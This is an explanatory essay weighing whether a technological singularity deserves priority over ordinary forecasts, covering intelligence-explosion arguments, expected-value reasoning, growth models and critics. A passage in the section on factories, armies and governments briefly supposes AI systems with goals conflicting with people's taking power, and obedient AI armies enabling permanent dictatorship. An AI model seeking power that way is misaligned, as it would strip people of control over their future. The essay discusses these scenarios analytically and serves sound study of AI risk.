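# Does a Technological Singularity Deserve Priority over Ordinary Forecasts?

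## What is the singularity, and why might it deserve priority?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises rapidly from human level to far above it, and upheaval in society follows. The proposed cause is an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The result would be superintelligence, or AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

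Some writers argue that a singularity would alter every part of society, so even a modest chance of one should outrank ordinary concerns about the future. Those concerns mostly come from ordinary forecasts, such as projections of population, pensions, public debt or climate, which assume that society will keep working in basically the same way. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument. Some think a singularity is very unlikely, and others doubt that anyone could do much about one in advance.

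### From Ulam to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary in which Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about how accelerating technology was changing human life. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam wrote this summary a year after von Neumann's death and was not quoting him. It does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam also described von Neumann's mixed record as a forecaster. He foresaw much of the political run-up to the Second World War, but then thought another calamity was extremely likely soon after it, and none came.

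The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He imagined a machine capable enough to design a better machine and predicted an "explosion" at that point. He thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough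 to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that some quotations omit.

Good, who first set out the mechanism, also saw building an ultraintelligent machine as an urgent priority. He begins his essay by saying that human survival depends on building one early.

The name in its present use comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to a 1983 opinion article by Vinge, but a later essay did more to spread it. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also quoted Ulam's sentence and judged that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge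 considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, later explained why he chose the word "singularity". In mathematics a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly. Neither comparison requires anything to become infinite. By then Vinge regarded the event as "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that did not involve a catastrophe.

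### One word, several claims

Vinge's essay combines three claims, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in 1998. The first is that technological change will become so fast that its curve turns almost vertical, the second is that superintelligence will appear, and the third is that nobody can know beforehand what will follow the singularity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg collected nine meanings of the term from the literature and found that they fall into much the same groups. One of the nine is the moment when progress is at its fastest and begins to slow down.

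Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Cheap energy and better factories might speed up growth without any machine outthinking people. Superintelligence might arrive and still behave in ways people could predict in outline. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, noticed that the modest versions of the claims support one another while the bold versions conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that the distant future is predictable and that smarter designers will not disturb the trend. Someone who believes that the future is unknowable, or that a sudden intelligence explosion will occur, has to reject that forecast.

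Chalmers sorted the uses by strength. In the loose sense, a singularity is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense it is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence actually go to infinity. A short calculation shows how that could happen on paper. Suppose that machine designers need two years of their own working time to build a successor that runs twice as fast and is 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two years by the calendar, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total is

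2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many generations would fit into those four years. Chalmers says physics rules this out, because energy is finite and signals have a top speed. But a singularity in the core sense requires only that the process run far past the human level before it meets a limit, and Chalmers sees no reason to think the human brain is close to that limit.

These distinctions matter more now that business leaders use the word freely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk agreed, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of its "foothills". TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) collected these remarks and replies from two computer scientists. Stuart Russell said that the singularity had not arrived and that Altman did not believe it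 had either, and Roman Yampolskiy said that rapid progress is not itself the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. Altman had been more careful in an essay a year earlier. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman wrote there of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which is AI doing the research that produces its successors, and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved.

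By November the business press had its own working definition. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. This is close to Chalmers's loose sense of the word. They may well be right, but such a turning point would still fall short of the event that Good and Vinge described. The argument for priority depends on superintelligence and its consequences, so someone can accept that change has become very fast without accepting the argument's starting point. Confusion between these senses may be why Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of a book on superintelligence, set aside the "miscellaneous notions" attached to the word "singularity".

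### The case for priority

Chalmers argued that a singularity would be one of the most important events in the planet's history. It could bring a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or it could end the human race. He concluded that "if there is even a small chance that there will be a singularity", people should consider what forms it might take and whether they can "influence the outcomes in a positive direction". He asked only that people think about these questions, and left open whether they would find anything to do.

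In 2009, the magazine GOOD published a bolder comparison in a series by Anissimov and Mijic, two advocates of the idea. Roko Mijic, who signed the second part, called smarter-than-human intelligence "worthy of more attention than other futuristic technologies", such as spaceflight and cleaner energy. He argued that human intelligence, which covers every useful skill that people perform with their brains, let one species take control of a four-billion-year-old biosphere within a few tens of thousands of years, with fatal results for many other species. He expected a change of the same order if researchers build something that surpasses humans as humans surpass chimpanzees, and called it "likely to be the most important event in the history of the human race". Greater intelligence would improve the ability that people use to develop other technologies, including spaceflight and clean energy.

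Mijic's comparison is between technologies, so it ranks superintelligence ahead of rockets but does not rank either against hospitals or pensions. Cleaner energy fits awkwardly on the list because much of the interest in it comes from climate projections, which are ordinary forecasts.

Between "this would be enormous" and "this should come first" lie several steps that short statements tend to skip. Other writers have also found it useful to divide the case: Muehlhauser (2012) treated the chance of human-level AI before 2100 and the chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow as separate claims. The full argument for priority needs six premises:

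1. A singularity would reach every part of society.
2. It is likely enough to count.
3. Decision-makers should weigh the stakes by their probability.
4. People can foresee its results well enough to act.
5. People alive now can affect those results.
6. Acting now beats waiting.

### A planner with $100 million

Suppose a planner has $100 million to spend on making the future better. One option is a set of flood defences for a stretch of coast where ordinary forecasts of population and sea level show people at risk. The other is work meant to make a singularity go well, if one comes. The usual tool for comparing a safe bet with a long shot is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. With invented numbers, and counting only lives saved, the comparison takes two lines:

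- Flood defences: 100% × 1,000 lives = 1,000 lives
- Singularity work: 1% × 1,000,000 lives = 10,000 lives

The long shot has ten times the expected value, although it fails 99 times in 100. The 1% in the second line is the chance that the planner's money changes the outcome from bad to good. If it were 0.1%, the two options would have the same expected value. The chance that a singularity happens is a separate number and could be far higher.

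The planner's result depends on each premise. If a singularity would transform only a few industries, the stakes might be 50,000 lives, the second line would come to 500, and the flood defences would be the better choice. The probability of a singularity also limits the value of preparing for one, because money cannot improve an event that never happens. With a million lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a singularity, even perfect control over its outcome would be worth no more than 100 lives. Chalmers argues that superintelligence is likely within centuries unless something intervenes, and critics put the odds much lower.

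The figures above rank the two options only if stakes should be weighted by probability. A planner who accepts every figure may still reject that premise, either by refusing to spend public money on something with a 99% chance of achieving nothing or by holding that very small probabilities should not drive decisions. Advocates usually take the premise for granted. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) admitted in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that nobody could be confident of human-level AI within a few decades, but recommended planning for the possibility because the stakes were so large.

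The expected value of working on the singularity also depends on whether planners can tell helpful work from harmful work. If they can't, they might have a 1% chance of saving a million people and an equal chance of dooming them, and the expected value is then zero, however large the stakes. I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In July 2026, according to Shivam, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing AI development if the need arises. Two planners could therefore agree about the size of the event and still fund opposing work. Vinge held that what comes after the singularity is unknowable, which is hard to reconcile with any plan to improve it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* partly answers this by saying that people can be sure the changes will be profound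 without knowing what they will be. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show planners which work would help.

To deserve priority, a singularity must also be something people can influence, since they can foresee an eclipse but cannot change it. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that intervention would be pointless if the outcome were already settled. Vinge thought that competition between firms and states made a singularity unstoppable once it was possible, but that people still had the "freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push can decide where an avalanche goes. He added that the right push might not be obvious. In the 2005 talk he was gloomier about a "hard takeoff", a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without clear warning. He thought it might be impossible to plan for rationally.

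A planner who grants all of this could still put the $100 million in the bank and wait until the problem is better understood. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI drew nearer, so they favoured early work whose benefits compound over time, such as starting research programmes. But nobody knows how long a planner can safely wait. Transpolitica warns that once superintelligence exists, matters will probably be out of human hands. A planner who waits for a clear signal may never get one, because the moment could pass unnoticed. In remarks reported by The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom compared it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the point of no return and everything looks the same as before.

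The premises support the conclusion in different ways. How much would change, how likely the change is and how far people can affect it are all matters of degree, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. The rule for weighing stakes and the ability to tell help from harm are closer to all-or-nothing. If either is missing, larger stakes cannot make up for it. The premise about timing determines only when the planner should spend, though a planner who waits too long may find nothing left to fund.

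### Priority over what?

How much support the argument needs depends on what "priority" means, and the word covers three quite different demands.

The mildest claim to priority is that the singularity deserves research attention. Two of Chalmers's critics thought other topics were more important. The AI researcher Drew McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett named society's dependence on the internet. In his reply, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers said that a topic can be important even if others matter more. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. He allowed that their thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody can judge that without first doing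 a fair amount of thinking.

This version doesn't need firm answers about foresight and influence, because finding them is part of the work. It is also cheap for a society. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, a hundred researchers would cost $20 million a year, and the planner could pay for all of them for five years. The world has very probably passed Chalmers's quota by now. The 1,100 people from four companies who signed an appeal suggest that the subject no longer lacks people who take it seriously, although signing an appeal is not the same as thinking hard about the problem.

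A demand for more money is harder to justify. It requires comparing the next $100 million with its best alternative use, such as the flood defences, and that takes all six premises, with numbers good enough to compare. It also depends on what other people have already funded, so the case for a ten-thousandth researcher may be weak even if the case for the first hundred was strong.

The strongest demand is that the prospect of a singularity should replace ordinary forecasts. Neither Chalmers nor Mijic asks for this, though Vinge's remark about discarding old models points towards it. A government would then stop using its pension projections for 2070, because the society they describe may not exist. A small chance of a singularity is not enough to justify this. If the chance is 1%, there is still a 99% chance that people will retire and draw pensions, and someone has to plan for them. The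 planner's flood defences also depend on ordinary forecasts, because the 1,000 lives in the first line come from forecasts of where people will live and how high the sea will rise.

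## Would a singularity really change everything?

The planner's figure of a million lives at stake in a singularity depends on the first premise, that a singularity would reach every part of society. The phrase "change everything" combines four claims, that the change would be broad (affecting many parts of life), deep (altering those parts a great deal), fast and permanent. Electricity, for example, brought broad and deep change but took decades to spread. The Black Death's effects were deep and fast, but Europe's population eventually recovered.

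The case for spending money depends most on the depth of the change. If the planner's $100 million buys a 1% chance of changing the outcome, it matches the flood defences once 100,000 lives are at stake. One engineered epidemic could endanger more people than that and leave pensions, schools and sea levels much as they were. Permanence adds to the stakes because a lasting loss also affects people not yet born. Speed matters because it leaves less time to respond. Breadth, the literal meaning of "everything", matters least to the planner. Only the claim that a singularity should displace ordinary forecasts requires it, since a pension projection still holds unless the change affects work, wages or lifespans.

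In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about it would move the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their scale runs from immediate human extinction to a civilisation of perfectly moral, cooperative people. The threshold does not require broad change, so a technology that let a dictatorship permanently seize 1% of all resources could count, even if everyone else kept the other 99%.

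### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that change would be deep and fast, starting from the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year companies can run a model of a given ability about ten times more cheaply, on about 2.5 times as much hardware. That growth makes little difference while AI does a small share of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, total effort grows at close to AI's rate. In their conservative scenario, AI doesn't set off runaway improvement in its own software and growth slows to fivefold a year, which still multiplies research effort by about 10 million over a decade.

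More researchers do not bring proportionally more discoveries. People find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work, and teams working at the same time duplicate one another. A formula from growth economics captures both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 is an assumption about duplication, and 2.4 comes from estimates of how much harder ideas became to find between 1930 and 2015. If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

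A century in a decade means ten times that pace. To reach it at once, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade:

21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

So the world would need roughly 600 times today's research effort, and in the conservative scenario it would have 10 million times today's effort. By the same formula, that much effort yields more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

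The apparently enormous margin depends on how far thinking can replace laboratory work. MacAskill and Moorhouse repeat the calculation with physical work and equipment supplying 30% of the input to research. If laboratories don't grow at all, the initial jump has to be 3.7 times larger, which is still well within the margin. But this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In a footnote, they describe a harsher version where extra researchers run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments, so growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises annual growth about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6%, even before ideas get harder to find. They acknowledge that the case is no longer clear on this model, but they still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not once AI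 matches human researchers.

To show what such a decade would be like, they squeeze the years from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows some 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

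The danger comes from uneven acceleration. If everything sped up tenfold, including people, history would take the same course in less time. But people cannot think, argue or learn ten times faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some institutions already lag behind events. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

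### From research to factories, armies and governments

Faster research would affect industry mainly through robots. Machines have always needed people to build, run and repair them, so a shortage of workers limits how many machines are worth having. If robots could do nearly all manual work, factories could make the parts for more factories, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. In a toy calculation by MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and their owners use three-quarters of them to do so. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. A robot that costs $100,000, does the work of five people earning $50,000 each and needs $25,000 a year in upkeep would pay for itself in under six months.

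A lack of energy would not stop this process early. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times the energy the world now uses. But this assumes far better robots than those of 2025, whose dexterity they compared to an extremely drunk person's. They also expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

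More industry would mean more weapons. Nuclear weapons raised the destructive power of the world's explosives ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and a larger industrial base could multiply today's arsenals again. Synthetic biology could produce pathogens deadlier than any natural plague. Rapid change would also unsettle deterrence. A state with a truly effective missile defence could strike first without fear of retaliation. If it expected its rivals to build the same defence, it might feel pressure to strike while it still had the advantage.

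Inside a country, AI could remove an old check on rulers. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An army of drones and a civil service of AI systems, all built to obey one person, would do neither. The ruler could also copy the regime's values exactly from one generation of machines to the next, whereas the loyalty of human followers wavers. A brief upheaval might so lead to lock-in, a state that is very hard to reverse. Alternatively, AI systems whose goals conflict with people's might take power themselves.

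Accelerating growth would widen small leads between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two economies that follow the same curve, e^(t²), with one a step ahead. When the follower is at step one, the leader is about 20 times as large. When the follower reaches step two, the leader is about 150 times as large.

The changes a singularity might bring differ in how much cooperation they need. A new medicine reaches patients only after trials, a regulator's approval and a doctor's prescription, while a weapon needs the consent of far fewer people. Slow institutions might therefore hold back the benefits of a singularity more than its dangers. A singularity would then not change everything, but it would be no less important to a planner.

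### What would slow it down

MacAskill and Moorhouse see slow institutions as a source of danger, while critics see them as a brake. The arithmetic behind the brake is what computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a process needs 100 days of work, and AI can do 90 of those days' work 100 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten stay the same, so the process takes 10.9 days and runs about nine times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would run only ten times as fast.

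| Share of the work that runs 100 times faster | Time left out of 100 days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 days | 9 times |
| 95% | 6 days | 17 times |
| 99% | 2 days | 50 times |

Two replies to Vinge from 1998 anticipated this objection. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford held that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, and glitches, power failures and the envy of everyone else would act like friction. For example, a quantity x that grows at the rate x² reaches infinity in a finite time. If the rate is reduced by a small drag term, kx³, x levels off at 1/k instead. Friction of this kind rules out infinity, but if k is tiny, the plateau is still enormous, and Chalmers's core sense of a singularity requires no more than that. Benford also expected that most of humanity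 would take no part in a singularity and would barely notice one. But a singularity could still harm people who took no part in it, just as the rise of human technology wiped out many other species.

The philosopher Max More had no doubt that AI would reach human level, but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and firms, so it would have to work mostly at their pace. He pointed out that businesses used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More's objection is to the speed of the change, though he still thought progress would accelerate beyond anything people are used to. He also allowed that physical change might come quickly if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account,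 the robots come after the AI, so at least part of the delay More expected would still apply.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI can also remove bottlenecks. If experiments are scarce, it becomes worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones and analysing the results. The prospect of large profits would also attract funding for more laboratories, where people and later robots could run more experiments at once. As the table shows, speeding up half of the stubborn 10% raises the overall gain from 9 times to 17. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a partial precedent. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. However, a predicted shape does not fully establish how a protein behaves, and researchers still need experiments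 for some of the properties that matter in drugs.

They also reply, less convincingly, that slow fields need not hold back the average, so a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine stood still. That may be right about the average, but it makes "a century in a decade" a smaller claim. A decade with a hundred years of new theorems and no new medicines would leave hospitals, pensions and most of daily life unchanged. They concede in a footnote that fast progress in one sector may do less for the whole economy than the average suggests, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink. Farming employed a large share of American workers in 1900 and now makes up less than 1% of US output.

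### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that normal technologies need not be mundane or predictable.

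Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's effects may well prove both broad and deep, but they deny that those effects will come quickly. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said they would take decades, because so many things have to go right before a more capable model becomes useful in the economy. Mounk recalled someone, now famous in Silicon Valley, who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Nine years later, California's housing crisis was as bad as ever. Mounk also reasonably objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. Narayanan comes close to conceding this in his World Bank slides, where his answer on the future of work is "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

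In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity, so the framework bears mainly on how likely a singularity is and less on what its effects would be. But Narayanan also claimed that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim is about effects, though it is compatible with deep and permanent change that arrives in stages.

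*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual start proves little, because AI's effects could arrive slowly at first and later differ from those of every earlier technology. The logic is fair, but anyone who expects such a break still has to explain what would cause it, and the usual explanation is again the intelligence explosion.

In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith described technological change as a series of separate surges, rather than a smooth curve or one great leap. In his account, firms adopt a technology once it is useful enough to be profitable. Productivity in that part of the economy then grows very rapidly, but the surge ends fairly soon. Smith cited research on electrification and computerised machinery, and described the result as many "little local Singularities". If different trades reach the threshold at different times, the economy as a whole can look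 calm while one trade after another goes through an upheaval. AI could eventually reach every part of society this way without everything changing at once. But the surges would overlap if AI improved so fast that many trades crossed the threshold within the same few years. Smith doubts that people could do much about an intelligence explosion, and he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains fairly soon with or without one.

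### Mathematics and business in 2026

By the end of 2026 AI had transformed mathematical research but had changed ordinary working life much less. On 6 October OpenAI released its AI agents' results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given them. The average solution used about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reported that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the agents did much more than search for exceptions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.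 djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) said that AIs, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like it had happened before in science.

The figures for business look different. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 14% of workers used generative AI daily and only 6% used agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It also cited a survey by the publisher Elsevier that found little use of AI in medicine for any single clinical task. In software, by contrast, AI could already do basic coding on its own.

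Mathematics is close to the best case for rapid progress through AI. It needs no laboratory, licence or customer, so AI can accelerate nearly all of the process. AI can speed up physics less, as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argued, because physicists ultimately rely on experiments to choose between theories that all work on paper. Even in mathematics, human understanding turned out to be a slow step. Many of OpenAI's papers run to more than 100 pages, and Hindustan Times expected mathematicians to need years to work out exactly what they contain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he was confident that people who understood the new ideas would find some, since advances in mathematics eventually lead to advances in science and technology.

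Computer security shows a similar gap between discovery and effect. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a research note from August, compared databases of known software flaws with databases of the flaws that attackers exploit. The number of known flaws was growing much faster than the number of exploited ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted in 2025 that mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would lag. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption. The events of 2026 fit both predictions, and physical production would be a better test. If robots start building robots and the number of factories doubles every few years, the delays that More and Narayanan described will have failed to slow physical production, where they should be strongest. But if AI outperforms the best scientists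 for a decade while drug approvals, construction and profits barely rise, the planner should cut the figure of a million lives, but not to zero, because an engineered plague or a permanent dictatorship could do its damage without a general speed-up of the economy.

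## How likely is a singularity?

The argument's second premise, that a singularity is likely enough to count, bundles several predictions together. Chalmers separated them. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

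1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be superintelligence before too long. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is slower than most advocates had in mind. He also qualified every line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

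Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence, the claim that AI can match human intelligence. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine that follows physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings well enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ahead should be able to do so much faster. A sceptic can answer that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or that something non-physical helps to run the brain. Chalmers saw little evidence for a non-physical process but did not regard the matter as settled.

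The extension premise rests on the observation that engineers can nearly always improve a program once they have it. A copied brain might be an exception, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than a rough one. But if a machine learns its abilities, its makers can improve the learning method or run it for longer. Someone who rejects this premise has to hold that human intelligence happens to be at or near the highest level anyone can build.

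Amplification depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the system that started the process. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21% and there is no explosion. Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most promising objection to his argument.

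To get a single probability of superintelligence, a planner has to multiply several others. Suppose equivalence has a 90% chance, extension has a 90% chance if equivalence holds, amplification has a 60% chance if extension holds, and the chance of escaping every defeater is 80%. The chance of superintelligence is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 39%. If the chance of amplification is 5% instead, the total drops to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but much of the serious disagreement is over amplification, and estimates of it can differ this widely.

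### The growth equation

Economists study amplification with an equation for the speed at which AI's capability, A, increases:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. Growth is slower than linear if r is below 0, linear if r is 0, and between linear and exponential if r is between 0 and 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date.

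The case r = 2 is easy to solve. If k = 1 and A starts at 1, dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives 1 − 1/A = t, so

A = 1 ÷ (1 − t).

A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite at t = 1. Other values of r give much tamer results over the same period:

| Time | A if r = ½ | A if r = 1 | A if r = 2 |
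|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The value of r depends on how research works, as the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains. A standard model from growth economics has the form

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula is the same one rearranged. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, and β allows for ideas getting harder to find as A rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model slows down.

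Growth need not slow down if AI does the research. Let A measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, and C the amount of computing power. The AI workforce is then L = C × A, so better AI also means more researchers. Substituting this into the model gives r = 1 + λ − β as the exponent on A, so growth explodes if λ is greater than β. If λ = 0.75, doubling efficiency doubles the workforce and multiplies its research output by about 1.68. If β = 0.5, the next ideas are only 1.41 times as hard to find, so the growth rate rises by 19% with every doubling. If β = 1, they are twice as hard to find, and the growth rate falls by 16%.

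MacAskill and Moorhouse used λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology as a whole, which would make r = −0.65 and rule out an explosion. But that β describes an economy whose technology takes about 55 years to double, whereas the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold every year. Whether AI can drive its own explosion depends on β for AI research, not β for the whole economy.

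The model also describes less than an intelligence explosion, because it increases the number of AI workers but not their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by some date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A × log(A), for example, A eventually exceeds every exponential but stays finite at every date. Growth of this kind could occur if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form, despite writing the best-known popular book on the singularity, because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

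Ord's more important point is that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real AI system has to finish an improvement before its successor can build on it. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes six months, a decade has only 20 cycles. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the steps become.

A process can reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many cycles fit into that time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. This happens when each cycle is half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's four-year example. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. Once infinitely many cycles fit, the size of each improvement hardly matters, provided that the improvements add up without limit. Ord illustrates this with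 two processes. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, yet there is a singularity.

Generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Ord expects the fast improvement loops to run out of improvements while the slow ones stay slow. He sketches a plausible explosion in which AI progress speeds up as machines take over the research, then settles into a much steeper exponential, and finally levels off.

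This makes a literal singularity unlikely, but the case for priority does not depend on one, because planners want to know how far AI will surpass people and how soon. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which take 20 years at one doubling every two years and ten months at one doubling a month. Both paths are exponential, but only the slower one leaves governments much time to react. Ord adds that if AI made AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without any change in the shape of the curve.

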